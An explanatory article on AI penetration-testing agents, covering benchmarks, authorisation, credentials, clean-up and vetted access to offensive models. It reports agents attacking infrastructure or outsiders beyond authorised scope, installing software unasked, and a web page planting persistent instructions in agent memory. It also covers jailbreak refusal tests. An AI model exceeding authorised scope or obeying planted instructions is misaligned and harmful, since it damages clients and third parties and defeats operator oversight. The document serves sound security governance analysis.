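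Weak performance on long attacks and scarce training data reinforce each other. Some developers now train models by letting them attack practice targets and rewarding success. A long attack rarely succeeds at first, so the model gets few rewards to learn from, and somebody has to reset the whole network after each attempt. Developers therefore train mostly on short puzzles, which do little to improve performance on long attacks. Using the same kinds of puzzle for training and testing also makes scores less reliable, since a model may have learned the format rather than the skill.

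Training works well where success is easy to check. He and colleagues describe a small model trained only to gain higher permissions on Linux machines. It succeeded 95.8% of the time and cost less than a hundredth as much to run as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus.

### How much of this still holds

The 31% figure is a poor estimate for current agents because it comes from running GPT-4o, which was already old when the review cited it, on a dozen mostly web-based targets. Some of the failures behind it also look specific to older models. For instance, about half of the filtering errors came from misreading version ranges written with mathematical symbols. The models understood the same ranges when they were written in words.

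PentestEval's results suggest that stronger models would do better. Asking the models to reason step by step barely helped GPT-3.5 choose an attack, but it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.32 to 0.55. In one scenario, all nine models missed an essential flaw that had no public record, but by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra was finding unknown flaws in well-protected software.

He et al. wrote in July that long attacks on realistic company networks remained largely unsolved. Four months later, two models took over AISI's Zero Energy range. This result from one small network isn't conclusive, but "largely unsolved" now overstates the difficulty for the best models.

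The difficulty with state has lasted longer. It was the most common problem in Yu and colleagues' November 2026 survey, and models tested on RangeFactory's networks often captured one machine without finishing the route. Many testers do not use the strongest models, so a problem can persist in practice after a leading model has overcome it in a range.

Better models can make evaluation harder, because they exhaust existing benchmarks. RangeFactory's records of long attacks may ease the shortage of training data.

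### Work that does not depend on the model

Permission is the clearest case, because only a system's owner can authorise a test of it, and even a highly skilled agent cannot infer that consent. Agents do differ in how well they respect the limits they are given. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did. However, Astra tried to attack outsiders in some of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations. Current systems offer no formal guarantee of staying within the authorised limits, as He and colleagues note.

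A client's priorities are also hard to infer from its network. A flaw that matters little on a test machine may matter a great deal on the payroll server, and the two machines can look alike to an agent. A model could draft a sensible risk rating if the client explained what each system was for, but the client would still have to decide which risks to accept and what to repair first.

If an agent damages a service or strays onto another company's system, the operator may be legally responsible, depending on contracts and on law that is still uncertain. Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni, in *The rise and rise of LLM-powered PenTesting systems*, review 28 systems and recommend that people control the scope, make high-impact decisions and approve commands. This would limit the harm an agent can do, but approving every command would make it much slower. The trial suggests that a tester choosing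 from an agent's suggestions can also approve something outside the scope without noticing.

Even a test that goes perfectly can expose confidential data to another company. A penetration test can turn up passwords, customer records and descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and an agent that runs on a provider's servers sends much of this to the provider. A testing firm can avoid that by running a model on its own machines. Small specialised models make this cheaper, but He et al. warn that a model trained on one class of weakness may not help with another.

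A person also has to sign off the results. Britain's CHECK scheme holds a named team leader responsible, and the payment-card industry's security standard requires regular tests with a defined scope and sets rules for reporting them. An agent can write the required report, but it cannot be sued or lose accreditation if the report is wrong. Regulators could one day decide to accept reports without a human signature, but better benchmark scores alone would not remove the requirement.

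### Found passwords and clean-up

The San Bernardino reviewers make detailed recommendations about passwords and other credentials that an agent finds during a test. Before the agent tries one, they want a record of:

- where it came from
- who owns it
- which target the agent may try it on
- when it expires
- which method of checking it the client has authorised.

These details matter because a password on a company server may open an employee's private account or a supplier's system, and the client cannot authorise anyone to enter either. The record would also address the loss of state by keeping each password attached to the right owner and target. Ordinary software could block any attempt that did not match the record. People would still have to supply some of the entries, because a file that contains a password rarely lists who may use it.

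The reviewers also warn against letting the same model carry out an action and judge whether it worked. They want an independent check of each action's effect, like the checks XBOW's validators perform.

After the test, they want the system to restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that the agent changed, and evaluators to measure how well it does so. Al-Sinani and colleagues report that agents have installed or downgraded software without being asked, so there can be more changes to undo than the tester expects. An agent that loses track of which machine it is working on may also lose track of what it changed there.

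Existing research gives little idea of how well agents clean up. Designers normally restore a range to its starting state after each run, so leaving a mess does not count against an agent. Only five of the 111 studies examined persistence, the stage in which an attacker leaves something behind to get back in. One of the five found that a malicious web page can plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they carry over to later sessions and other sites. A thorough clean-up may therefore have to include the agent's memory as well as the client's machines.

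### Safeguards and vetted access

Model providers also limit what testers can automate. A model cannot reliably tell an authorised test from a criminal attack, so providers offer the strongest help only to approved customers.

OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It trained the model to refuse more often. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work for a small group of testers first, then for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

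A tester outside the programme may get an explanation of a weakness from the model but no help proving that it is real, and must then exploit it by hand or with another model. Published scores can hide this difference, because OpenAI's results for Astra come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the one ordinary customers get.

Approved users also face interruptions if monitoring wrongly flags their work. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate security work, including long tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the software may prompt the user to review a suspicious action before continuing. In agents that developers build through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. An unattended test could therefore end with part of the scope unexamined and changes still in place on the client's machines. OpenAI does not say how often false alarms occur.

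The practitioner survey had no separate category for safeguards, so it does not measure how many testers safeguards hinder. Safeguards do affect the choice of model, as they did in Yu and colleagues' trial. Firms can pick a model that rarely refuses, but the agent may be weaker.

Even a firm that a provider has vetted and given full access to the strongest model needs a signed scope for every job, because the provider's approval, which usually covers many tasks, does not replace the client's consent to a test of particular systems.
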